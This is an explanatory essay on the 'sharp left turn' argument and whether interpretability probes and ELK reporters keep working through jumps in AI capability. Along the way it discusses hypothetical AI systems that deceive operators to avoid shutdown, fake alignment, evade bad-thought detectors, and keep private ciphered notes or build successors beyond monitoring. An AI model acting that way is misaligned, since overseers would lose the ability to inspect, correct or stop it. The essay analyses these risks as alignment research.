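# The sharp left turn argument that interpretability findings will not survive jumps in AI capability

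## What Soares and Yudkowsky argued in 2022

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical point in AI development at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment, or tendency to pursue what its makers intend, does not. Nate Soares named it in June 2022. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to Yascha Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had published the core of the idea ten days earlier. Both expect an AI that goes through such a turn to kill everyone unless someone first solves problems that, in 2022, they saw almost nobody working on.

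A smaller part of their case concerns interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. These models are neural networks, made up of billions of numbers that no engineer chose. A training procedure called gradient descent changes those numbers in small steps to reduce the network's error, and no one fully understands how the resulting network works. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a single concept from the network's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true.

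Interpretability research produces findings and methods. A finding is a fact about one model's internals, such as which direction in its activity encodes a particular concept. A method is the procedure that produced the finding, and researchers can run it again on another model. A capability jump, meaning any large gain in what an AI can do over a short time, might invalidate only the findings, or it might also stop the methods from working. A sharp left turn is one kind of capability jump, but others could leave alignment intact. Soares mostly writes about "tools", which could mean findings or methods.

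### Why abilities would outrun alignment

LessWrong, the forum that hosted most of the debate, dates Soares's post "A central AI alignment problem" to 15 June 2022 on its *Sharp Left Turn* page. Soares predicts in the post that some team will eventually have an AI that works well enough in situations unlike those in its training data to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would not need specific training for its best feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers. Soares expects the AI's alignment to prove shallow at the same moment.

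The argument's precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes only for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success at getting one's genes into later generations. Apes could not reason about fitness, but they furthered it by acting on hunger and lust. Humans can reason about fitness, yet they invented condoms, which work against it. Critics have disputed how much this one biological case can show about machines, and Soares says the post summarizes the prediction of a jump more than it argues for it.

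Soares offers a mechanism for the jump. He thinks good reasoning resembles the bottom of a bowl, where a marble ends up no matter where in the bowl it starts. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every particular fact about adding up apples. An AI that training pushes far enough will therefore slide toward good reasoning, and this slide is the sharp left turn. Soares calls the bowl an attractor well and adds that it has a free parameter, which is what the system is optimizing for. An AI that misunderstands chemistry will fail at both making diamonds and curing diseases, so either goal creates pressure to get chemistry right. No similarly strong pressure determines whether the AI cares about diamonds or cures, or pulls its goals toward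 the ones its makers prefer.

Soares also argues that the jump in capability itself undermines alignment. Being switched off would interfere with nearly any goal, so an AI that gets better at working out how to achieve its goals will tend to treat its willingness to be switched off as an obstacle. He compares this kind of built-in restraint to a mistake in arithmetic, which people stop making once they learn arithmetic properly.

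A fictional team called OpenMind illustrates how this would look in a laboratory. OpenMind puts its systems into video games and simulated worlds, and finds that they readily pursue an objective the operators describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for having little impact. The systems learn to answer moral questions as easily as any others, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. Its training to accept shutdown fails, and it will deceive its operators if that helps it stay on. The team had also trained the system to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that correction easily survives the turn because it made the system more accurate and therefore more capable.

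Soares explains in footnotes that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and the improved version does so again, is one route to the turn but not a requirement. Humans cannot redesign their own minds, yet they became far more capable than other animals. Soares has in mind something closer to intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

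In the other footnote, Soares responds to the complaint that nothing could count against the theory. Soares says in advance that a language model handling moral questions well would not count, and that people already have most of the warning evidence they will ever get. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind. AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, but Soares names no thresholds and only hopes to recognize them on sight. That is candid, and it also means nobody can check the prediction against the models built since 2022.

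Soares hardly discusses interpretability in this post. His closest remark is an aside that a science of minds may be somewhat easier than physics, because people have more introspective access to a working mind than to low-level physical fields.

### The items on interpretability in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky (2022) had covered both subjects on 5 June in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be lethal. In its original opening, he described the essay as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, notes that Soares's post elaborates on something already in *AGI Ruin*. Three items on the list plainly overlap with the post.

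In item 15 Yudkowsky writes that fast gains in capability seem likely and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. His example is that humans diverged from genetic fitness well after they took up farming, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst too fast for natural selection to respond. Item 21 is the attractor well argument in different words. When an AI has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and gradient descent corrects the belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training case and goes wrong elsewhere. In item 22 Yudkowsky adds that a fairly simple core explains why general intelligence works, and that alignment has no such core.

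The items on reading a model's internals make quite different claims from one another, and most of them do not depend on a jump.

According to item 25, nobody in 2022 knew what went on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and a graph of where one layer of a network directs its attention did not show whether the system was planning to kill people. Of all the items, this is the one most likely to be outdated by new research, and researchers still disagree about how far it holds. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the reception of a 26,000-word blog post by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that networks only look tangled because researchers have misread them. For example, a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats turns out to track a V shape that the two have in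 common. One researcher called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Item 26 would hold even if Cammarata were entirely right. If researchers could read a medium-strength model completely and saw that it was planning to kill them, they would know not to run it. Yudkowsky argues that they would not "thereby" know how to build a stronger model that makes no such plans, and that if DeepMind held its system back for this reason, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world two years later. This argument does not depend on a sharp left turn, because researchers would still not know how to build a safe model even if every finding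 carried over from each model to the next.

The word "thereby" leaves open the possibility that interpretability could help indirectly, since developers who can read a system's plan can at least change the training, try again and check again. In item 27, Yudkowsky responds to the crudest version of this approach, training a model against a detector of bad thoughts. He argues that this favours better thoughts but also bad thoughts that the detector misses.

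Of these items, only item 33 bears directly on whether findings transfer. In it, Yudkowsky writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". An interpretability finding matches something inside the network to a human concept. If nothing in the network corresponds to that concept, the match is wrong or at best rough.

But Yudkowsky does not mention any change over time there. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was far below any dangerous level, and MIRI's copy of the essay still uses it despite having a newer opening. If the contents of GPT-3 were already that alien, interpretability should have failed from the start. Findings would hold for years and then fail in a jump only if a model first thought in more or less readable concepts and later took up new ones, which is a separate claim. Item 14 comes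 closer to that claim by describing a superintelligence "thinking very different thoughts" from those of the systems that developers had trained. However, item 14 describes a failure of the training against bad behaviour, not of anyone's ability to read the model.

### The explicit claim, a month later

Soares (2022) made the separate claim on 12 July in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a review of how about a dozen research proposals would cope with the turn. Most of the post is dialogue with imaginary versions of the researchers, and Soares warns that the real ones may not recognize themselves. One proposal would train a second system alongside an AI to report what the AI knows. Soares replies that the AI's concepts "might rapidly get totally uninterpretable" to that second system, much as brain scans that had worked on earlier mammals would fall short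 on the first one to do abstract mathematics. This is the first example in the three texts of a tool that works and then stops working because of a jump in capability. Soares hedges the claim with "might" and supports it with an analogy, but offers no experiment or derivation.

Later in the same post Soares addresses interpretability as a whole, in reply to an imaginary Neel Nanda, who in real life runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. For interpretability to solve the hard problem, Soares says, three things would have to be true:

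- the tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AI that has already taken the turn;
- that AI has an architecture that makes it especially easy to aim at a concept of people's choosing;
- the tools give people so deep an understanding of this alien mind that they can do the aiming.

Soares doubts all three conditions. Only the first concerns whether the tools survive a jump in capability. The other two concern steering and would remain open even if every probe still worked after a jump, so a critic who proved Soares wrong about the tools would have removed only one of three obstacles. The conditions are for interpretability to be enough to solve the hard problem, which is a much higher bar than being useful.

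Soares "full-throatedly" endorses more work on interpretability. He thinks better tools would help even if they never met the conditions, most likely by making some other plan, one that does not exist yet, more effective. Rob Bensinger, who helped write the post, goes further in a reply included in it and calls understandability the field's big bottleneck. Soares likes the reply. The complaint is that researchers had set themselves less ambitious, more achievable targets, and that their progress was consistent with never understanding an AI deeply enough to reshape it in whatever time remains after someone builds one. Soares also has a grim suspicion that interpretability will help make AI more capable long before it is good enough to make AI safe.

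The post discusses a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that, if it succeeded, would remove much of the worry about alien concepts. Wentworth suspects that objective facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful. If so, concepts would have a common format, and people who mastered it could understand an AI's concepts and identify them in a way that holds up when the AI's picture of the world changes. Soares thinks this is wrong, at least the part about understanding an alien mind this way, but saves the reasons for another time and still welcomes the proposal as one of the few that address the actual problem. Soares therefore thought research might show that concepts are stable, but expected that it would not.

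### Statements since 2022

Soares and Yudkowsky restated their wider case in 2025 in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement discusses interpretability several times. The page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* opens with "No". Soares and Yudkowsky then say they are fans of interpretability research. About a decade earlier, they had advised a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to, and they say they would give the same advice today.

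The page also describes one of the more impressive interpretability results they had seen by December 2024. Language models at the time tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activate each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had another AI summarize the results in English. When the researchers asked the model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activity was in positions associated with the 11 September attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, and the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work, then remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program.

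They guess that the field would have to get 50 to 5,000 times further than it has before it could deal with the main problems in AI. (Hilton's 0.01%, or one part in 10,000, was an estimate of how much people understand now, not of how far they are from what safety requires.) They find it hard to see interpretability ever catching up at its current pace, because each new generation of models brings a large jump in complexity. This is a milder claim than the one from July 2022, which was that a working tool stops working when the AI takes up new concepts. Under the milder claim, the tools may keep improving and still fall further behind, though more money or faster research could in principle close the gap. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is consistent with this claim when it answers "Probably" to a question in the supplement's list about whether intelligence is understandable in principle.

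Soares and Yudkowsky still make the argument in item 26 almost unchanged. They warn that reading an AI's mind does not automatically let anyone shape it as they like. The Transluce demonstration fits a little awkwardly with this, since reading the model led directly to a repair, though correcting one answer about decimals is far from choosing what a system will pursue. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they allow that lucky developers might read an AI's thoughts and catch it considering which parts of its plan the operators are least likely to understand, but this would not give the developers a way to make it stop. They find it all too plausible that a young AI will openly tell its makers that it is going to betray them one day, and that the company will blame alarmist training data and train the AI to keep quiet.

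The same list of questions also covers whether people could read the reasoning that many models now write out in English instead of studying their internals. Its answer is that this helps less than people might hope, because the written reasoning already shows signs of not matching the model's actual reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports a related problem in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a full account of how networks work to research that can help safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic is therefore relying more on the kind of tool that Soares expected to fail after a jump in capability,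 partly because its models have become more capable.

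## Brain scans across evolution and the reporter that must keep up

Soares uses a thought experiment about brain scans to argue that interpretability would fail if AI capabilities jumped. He directs this argument at a research proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

ARC posed ELK as the problem of getting a model to report what it internally knows, which its output may not reveal. A model that predicts what a security camera will record might work out that a thief has taped a photograph over the lens and still correctly predict footage of a quiet room. ARC hopes to train a reporter alongside the model, a second part that would use the model's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the room is really quiet. Unlike a probe, which reads a single concept, a reporter should be able to answer any question about what the model knows.

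Soares, who calls the reporter the "ELK head", describes a plan that adds a third system. This system uses the reporter's answers to expose bad behaviour while the AI is still in training, so that gradient descent can remove that behaviour. The plan assumes that if gradient descent can find an intelligent reasoner, a matching search should find a decoder for it.

### The scans, and two further objections

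In the thought experiment, scientists scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and want the animals to care about genetic fitness. Early mammals feel hunger but cannot yet represent fitness, so the scientists plan to correct the animals' goals once they are clever enough to understand it. Meanwhile, the scientists mostly decode the visual cortex and can tell roughly what an animal is visualizing, and this keeps working up to the primates. Then one species invents an internal language and abstract concepts, and tools for decoding images are little help in understanding someone who is reasoning about topology. Soares expects a reporter's abilities to "fall off a cliff" in the same way, just when the AI's abilities start to work far outside its training.

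The comparison supports only the weaker claim that interpretability findings would become incomplete. A mathematician also has a visual cortex, and what the scientists learned about it could still be true. Their scanner would still record activity, but they have no account of the new kind of thought, so their findings cover a smaller share of what the brain is doing. A reporter in that position would be incomplete, which is dangerous if the AI plots in the part that the reporter misses. For the reporter's existing answers to become wrong, the AI would also have to change how it represents the things it already understood, and the topology story doesn't show that it would.

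Soares has two other objections that do not depend on the scans. One is that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humanity's technological knowledge grew suddenly by accumulating in culture, not in genes, and an AI might also learn most of what makes it dangerous outside training. Developers who planned to correct it through gradient descent would then have no quick or easy way to do so.

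The other objection applies to a reporter that does keep pace. It would have to understand an alien and probably very messy mind, and the first systems able to do that may already have gone through a sharp left turn. Somebody would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own turn. Soares thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at anything, even a simple physical target such as making diamonds. Truthful answers are a harder target because they involve the operators' state of mind and questions such as which translations of the AI's foreign concepts would count as manipulation.

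### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied in a long comment under the post. He pictures the reporter changing along with the model, rather than as an outside AI that tries to decode a finished mind. He usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how developers who have a good reporter before the step could find a good one after it. If they can always do this, developers who start with a good reporter will have one throughout training, however much the model changes in total.

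The scientists in the thought experiment also keep their tools up to date for millions of years, and fail only because the last change is sudden. Christiano's scheme would fail in the same way if a single training step changed the model too much, or if the model changed a lot between steps. Christiano therefore reads the passage about scans as either a bare statement that ELK might be unsolvable or a repeat of the objection about gradient descent.

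Christiano had already considered that objection and lists four other places new abilities might come from. One is a search that the model runs itself, for example for hypotheses that fit its data. He thinks aligning this search is much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers have no direct access to it and would need to use gradient descent to teach the model to align it. This can work only if training rewards an aligned search and an aligned search is nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thinks ARC's approaches would provide the right reward if they worked at all. He sees no reason in principle why an aligned search should be much harder to learn, though this is hard to discuss before anyone has a full scheme.

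Something like natural selection might also happen inside the model, so that patterns of thought that are good at gaining influence come to dominate it. Christiano finds this trickier because the model has less control over the process. He allows that a large enough network could be catastrophically misaligned before any training, through competition among patterns of activity in a single pass. One possible remedy is to run deliberate searches more powerful than the accidental one. This seems tough to him, but not obviously impossible.

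The remaining possibilities are that the model reasons about how to think better, or that it adopts new algorithms with their own alignment problems. Christiano argues that a model that is aligned so far will try to think in ways that keep it aligned, just as humans who cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe would have built a culture that increased it. The model could still make a mistake, as people who want human flourishing might accidentally build an AI that wants paperclips. Christiano would treat the model like future generations of humans, who will face their own alignment problems and whom people today can only try to prepare. AI would make the new problems arrive sooner, but it would also help solve them faster.

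Christiano grants that some of these are real problems but thinks none of them is fatal. But his hope for the internal search depends on a solution to ELK, which nobody had in 2022. For new algorithms, he hopes the AI will help, which requires it to be aligned already when it starts inventing them. Soares expects its alignment to have failed by then.

More broadly, Christiano does not find it helpful to speak of a "capabilities well", the bowl in the marble picture, until somebody explains what it looks like, why it poses different problems from gradient descent and why particular proposals would fail in it. ARC writes down a specific way for an AI to stay competent far outside its training. The AI might have a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, reason validly through longer chains of deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. The researchers then ask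 why that computation still matches reality in new situations, and whether the reporter would too. Christiano finds no dealbreaker when he does this.

An obvious response is that nobody can write down an alien way of thinking in advance. Christiano suggests some substitutes. Researchers can take a fact about good reasoning that humans could easily have missed, pretend that humans did miss it, and check whether the scheme would still work.

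John Wentworth objected that this method automatically fails if the hard part is stating the problem concretely. He thinks that researchers often notice many proposals running into similar trouble before they can define it, and that they should then work on defining it. He compared waiting for a precise statement to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial has finished.

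Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a failure, not a formal definition. He would accept the sharp left turn as a name for a pattern if researchers had watched plausible proposals fail that way. But he said existing proposals fail for more basic reasons, such as models that deceive their trainers, or a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's that makes it hard or even meaningless to elicit what the model knows. Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this, although elsewhere in the thread he still held that Christiano was ignoring a useful class of evidence.

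Christiano agrees that a model's concepts may be hard to translate, and counts this among the problems ARC already has. But he disputes that a jump in capability adds a different kind of problem. He is right that Soares never describes a computation that would defeat a reporter, so the cliff remains a possibility supported only by an analogy.

### A probe on a concept that moves

A toy example, the author's own, shows why the speed of change matters so much. Suppose a network represents whether a statement is true as a direction in its internal activity. The activity for true statements clusters around one point and the activity for false statements around another, at a distance Δ. Both clusters have random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A probe measures activity along some direction and answers "true" on one side of the midpoint and "false" on the other. If the probe's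 direction is at an angle θ to the concept's true direction, the two centres look only Δ cos θ apart to it. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the probability that the probe is right is

Φ((Δ/2σ) cos θ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If Δ is four times σ, a perfectly aimed probe is right 97.7% of the time. If further training turns the concept's direction and nobody adjusts the probe, its accuracy falls to 95.8% at 30°, 84.1% at 60° and 50%, which is chance, at 90°. The original direction is then out of date, but researchers can still use the same method to fit a new probe. If they refit after every 1° of drift, they never lose more than 0.002 percentage points of accuracy, even if the concept ends up at right angles to where it started. If they wait for 60° of drift, they will by then be using a probe that gets about one answer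 in six wrong.

Refitting requires newly labelled examples, and in this simple world the old probe can supply the labels. Researchers can use it to sort a large set of new examples, then aim the new probe from the average "false" example to the average "true" one. A probe 60° off then produces a replacement that is only about 15° off and right 97.4% of the time. But a probe 90° off sorts the examples at random, and its replacement is no better. This is roughly why Christiano's step-by-step scheme could work, and why one large change that nobody monitored could make it fail. Refitting is harder in real networks because the old direction may have come to encode some other concept, which would mislead the new probe.

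### What refitting cannot repair

Refitting does not help if an AI starts to use a concept that people do not have, because there is no old probe to refit and nobody can label examples as true or false. Scientists who had never heard of topology would have this problem when scanning the brain of the first topologist, however good their scanner was.

A reporter has a related problem even with familiar concepts, because people can only grade answers they can check. On those questions, a reporter that gives the answer a human would believe scores the same as one that gives the answer encoded in the model. Their answers differ when people are wrong, as with the photograph over the lens, which is when a reporter is most needed.

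*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) includes a small test of whether probes work beyond the kind of examples they were fitted on. The experimenters used language models trained to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt, but not when the name was Alice. Probes fitted on Alice's examples still predicted the correct answers in Bob's, although the models' own output did not. Probes fitted only on easy examples did just slightly worse on hard ones, which is encouraging for anyone who can label only the easy cases. But the experimenters also knew the answers to the hard questions, and the models did not gain any new abilities between the fitting and the test, so the experiment covers harder uses of a familiar concept but not new concepts.

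Refitting also doesn't help with thinking that happens outside the network. One commenter under the post imagined a language model whose weights no longer change but which can write notes to itself, test its ideas and record the results. It could become much more capable without further gradient descent, and might keep its notes in a private cipher. Another commenter asked what interpretability could do about an AI that persuades a more capable system to act for it, or builds successors that do most of the thinking. A third described a form of training in which the model thinks and learns for a billion subjective seconds, or about 30 years, between training steps.

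These cases are the most serious form of the objection about gradient descent. In the case of the notes, the probe's angle could stay at 0° while the AI works out its plans in the notes. Christiano's argument goes from one training step to the next, so it does not cover a long period without training unless the AI is already aligned and wants to stay that way. The network still has to process the notes whenever it reads or writes them, so a probe for deception might detect something then. A successor with its own network would need new probes built from scratch.

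### Wentworth's requirements

Wentworth has a more ordinary complaint about interpretability, which is that researchers must redo much of their work whenever a new network comes out, and even more of it when the architecture changes. In most sciences knowledge accumulates, and nobody has to rediscover the laws of mechanics for each new machine. When a reader asked what an interpretability programme aimed at the sharp left turn would look like, Wentworth gave three requirements:

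- The tools have to keep working through changes of architecture, training method or the model's own concepts, without a large new investment each time.
- They have to tie structures inside the network very reliably to something people understand, such as a search process or an object in the world. A loose correlation is not enough.
- There has to be some guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking goes around the structures that the tools can read.

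Wentworth added that understanding each of 100 parts separately is not the same as understanding the whole system. If it were, neural networks would be easy to understand, because a single neuron is very simple.

Wentworth is asking for more than Christiano. If developers update the reporter at every step, old findings don't have to stay valid, but Wentworth wants what researchers learn about one network to apply to the next. He hopes this is possible because he expects very different minds to share certain concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. He wants to prove "selection theorems", which would state what structures a given kind of environment produces in the networks trained in it. A researcher who found a useful circuit in one network could then work out which feature of the world produced it, and use that to find the matching circuit in a network with a different design. Wentworth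 also thinks an AI gains no ability by using unnatural concepts. If he is right, an AI that had gone through a jump would still largely use concepts that people could identify.

He acknowledged that the theorems did not exist yet. He was scathing about the shortcut of having one neural network interpret another, comparing it to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. The same criticism applies to a reporter that is itself a large network nobody understands, and it resembles the objection that a reporter able to keep up would also need to be aligned.

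In a comment under Soares's post, Michael Cohen doubted that shared concepts would be enough. People would also need to know the format in which a mind stores them, and Cohen expects many formats to be equally natural. Soares is even more pessimistic. He thinks it very unlikely that either natural abstractions or wild success in ordinary interpretability will let people aim one of the first AGIs, though he finds the interpretability route slightly more plausible.

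### Animal brains and the shortage of time

In September 2022 Ben West challenged the brain scan example by pointing out that scientists who want to understand human brains spend much of their time, perhaps most of it, studying the brains of other animals. This would be strange if findings from animals were useless for humans. Rob Bensinger replied that the main reason is ethical, since researchers may do things to animals that they may not do to people. His reply weakens West's evidence but doesn't remove it, because limits on human experiments don't explain why researchers would study animals if that taught them nothing about humans.

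West then asked whether Soares thought that someone could understand a chimpanzee's brain perfectly and still completely fail to predict human behaviour, or only that animal research is much less efficient and will not produce useful results in time.

Bensinger said that the first version sounded too strong. He expected Soares or Yudkowsky to say so if they believed that a perfect understanding of GPT-3 would be totally useless. As Bensinger understood the view, interpretability researchers were making no meaningful progress towards such an understanding, while much other alignment research assumed that no transition like the one from chimpanzees to humans was coming. Also in this view, once somebody builds the equivalent of a human, people will have little time to align it before the technology spreads and someone destroys the world by accident. Understanding human thought might even be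 easier than understanding chimpanzee thought, but it would be a new problem with a much closer deadline.

This is Bensinger's account of a colleague's view, and it is considerably milder than the claim that a reporter would abruptly fail. On this account, researchers could make their tools work again after a jump, but might not do so soon enough. How much is lost then depends on how long they take to refit the tools and how much the AI's concepts change in the meantime. Neither Bensinger nor Soares estimates either quantity.

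## The DeepMind team's plan for getting through a jump

In 2022, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a plan to use interpretability to find a model with good goals before a sharp left turn, then rely mostly on the model itself to keep those goals. Developers would not need to refit their interpretability tools in the middle of the jump because they would have finished using them. The team members considered this the most promising plan they knew of, but they listed many ways it could fail.

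### Three claims about a jump

The team broke Soares's argument into three claims:

- Claim 1: an AI's capabilities will generalize far, so that it performs well in many domains for which nobody trained it.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
- Claim 3: people will be unable to prevent the transition or align the AI during it, because they do not notice in time or cannot make progress fast enough.

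Two optional additions make claim 1 more alarming. Claim 1a is that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and claim 1b is that they do so in a sudden phase transition.

Like Soares, the team thinks an AI's capabilities could generalize far if it did much of its learning outside training. The team cites external notes and the sources of new ability that Christiano listed, and suggests that training might also find a general way of learning that replaces many specialized rules of thumb. Added memory could also let the AI's knowledge build up to a critical point. Developers who try to restrict its memory might fail, because the AI's outputs change the world and leave traces in its later inputs.

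A sudden transition could happen if an AI is steadily improving at many skills but is held back by the lack of one, which might be situational awareness. A model that learns how its own training and deployment work can suddenly make plans with knowledge it already had. The team compares this to the way a few worked examples in a prompt can bring out an ability that a language model acquired in training. Nobody updates the network at that moment, so alignment techniques that work through gradient descent cannot counter the change.

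These mechanisms would affect interpretability differently. If one new skill unlocks many others, most of the network may stay the same, and old findings about it could remain true even though the AI can do far more. If the AI improves by using external notes, the findings would remain true but be incomplete. A new general way of learning threatens the findings most, because the network might stop using the parts that researchers had understood. A jump in performance is therefore not enough reason to expect findings to fail.

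### Whether evolution is evidence for a jump

Much of the case for a jump rests on the takeoff in human abilities. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on little except their genes. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning too, which Pope says explains the takeoff without brains suddenly becoming much better at learning. Pope estimates that a brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, at two updates a second. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture would move about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

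AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. To repeat the human case, they would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it billions of times more optimization than the process around it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. He also cites a nested learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of that computation and got about the same performance.

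Pope still thinks progress could become very fast, either because AI does AI research or because it gathers its own training data. He expects these gains to be less abrupt than those humans made, and easier to study in advance. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and doubts that any of the advances would break any of the techniques. He urges researchers to test this prediction.

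Pope makes one major exception, for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internals. The convolutional networks used for images and the transformers behind language models need different interpretability techniques, and probably contain different kinds of circuits. So Pope, a leading critic of the sharp left turn, agrees with Soares that interpretability is unusually fragile. But he is thinking of changes in architecture, which developers make deliberately, while Soares worries about new concepts, which may appear without anyone noticing.

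In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes also considers evolution a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out part of what made humans powerful. People pass ideas on, but they can also tell which ideas make sense and keep building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do this in every field might go far beyond human knowledge without anyone giving it new data.

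Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who created the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to spread their genes, gave them drives such as a taste for sugar, and tested the design in Africa as it was then. Ev returns today and finds ice cream, hormonal contraception and video games. People still have the same kind of brain, but their own inventions have put them in situations that Ev never tested. Byrnes expects AI to surprise its makers in the same way once it can learn without limit.

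Byrnes considers that transition the sharp left turn, and in 2025 he thought it had not yet started. He would bet that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and he cynically expects people to squander the time. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so he may no longer be right that public models largely lack this kind of learning.

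Evolution shaped humans without any inspection of their thoughts, and Byrnes accepts that interpretability and supervision could make an important difference with AI. He doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, because the AI will keep learning afterwards. He seems to find more value in supervising the AI while it runs, including with interpretability tools. That would make methods researchers can apply repeatedly more useful than findings collected once.

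### Finding a model with good goals

The DeepMind plan takes for granted that a jump will come. Beforehand, developers look for a "goal-aligned" model, one that has beneficial goals and enough situational awareness to reason about them. It should acquire the goals first. A model that understands its training while it still has bad goals has a reason to pretend to share its makers' goals, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The team therefore proposes a decision tree with four branches:

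- If the model has situational awareness but no goals, restart the search.
- If it has bad goals or shows early signs of deception, restart the search.
- If a jump is approaching and the model is not goal-aligned, restart the search.
- If it has good goals but no situational awareness, train it to become aware.

Each of these branches requires developers to know what is happening inside the model. They would use ELK to learn whether it believes it is in training and what goals it believes it has, and other interpretability tools to look for early signs of deception. More advanced tools might let them redirect the model's internal search toward a better goal instead of starting again. The team also hopes that research on abstraction will help people judge the goals, that selection theorems of the kind Wentworth wants will improve the search, and that studies of earlier transitions will help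 predict the next one.

The plan can still work if these tools fail once the jump begins, provided that developers can trust the model to manage the transition. If it works, Soares's brain scan argument is much weaker, because nobody would need the scanner when the first topologist appeared. But the scientists in Soares's story could not have made their animals care about genetic fitness before the jump, because the animals had no concept of it yet.

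One commenter raised a similar problem with the plan, arguing that an AI cannot have the goal of human flourishing before it understands what "human" and "flourishing" mean, and that at best it has a rough stand-in for that goal. The team says that keeping good goals might take a deeper understanding of people than a model would have before the jump. Language models may have less of this problem than Soares's early mammals, since they learn a lot from text about what people want.

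The tools would also have to be extremely reliable before the jump. Suppose that a fraction g of candidate models have good goals, that the tools miss a bad model with probability m, and that they wrongly reject a good one with probability f. The probability that an accepted model is good is then

g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)m].

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of candidate models are good and the tools wrongly reject 10% of those. If the tools miss 5% of the bad models, developers accept about one candidate in 17, and only 15% of the models they accept are good. If the tools miss 0.1%, 90% of accepted models are good, but developers must test about 100 candidates for each one they accept. Every candidate may require an expensive training run. The calculation also assumes that the tools stay equally good throughout. That would be optimistic if developers changed their training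 in response to each failure and so trained later models to escape detection.

The team worries that deceptive models may vastly outnumber good ones, that training may favour the deceptive ones, and that searching for a good model may cost more than developers are willing to pay. Interpretability methods in 2022 could show how a network stored basic facts, but not its complex goals and beliefs. Even if developers were correctly warned of a jump, they would not know when it would come or whether the model would emerge aligned, so restarting might throw away a good model.

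### Keeping the goals

A model with good goals has a reason to protect them, since a later version with different goals would not pursue them, but it is less clear whether it could. The team points out that human values survived the invention of language and writing, but it doesn't put much weight on this. People may still care about relationships and status because selection kept favouring those values, without any deliberate effort to preserve them.

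The model would also need to think about its own goals before it became generally good at planning. The team finds this plausible, because many people who are not good planners can still foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. The team thinks a model that expected a jump to corrupt its goals would choose not to go through it. But the model might not notice subtle changes in its goals or foresee where a new way of thinking would lead.

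Developers might then have to help the model stay aligned, which would require their tools to keep working during the jump. For example, Christiano's method for aligning a search that the model itself runs depends on ELK, and the team warns that developers may be unable to tell whether it has worked. One of the team's three main reasons for doubting the whole plan is that people may not see enough of what is happening inside the model to help it stay aligned.

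Another commenter objected that a model could become dangerous even if its goals stayed the same, because those goals might have matched what people wanted only while its abilities were limited. For instance, a trading AI whose only goal is to make money might serve its customers well until it discovers more profitable things to do.

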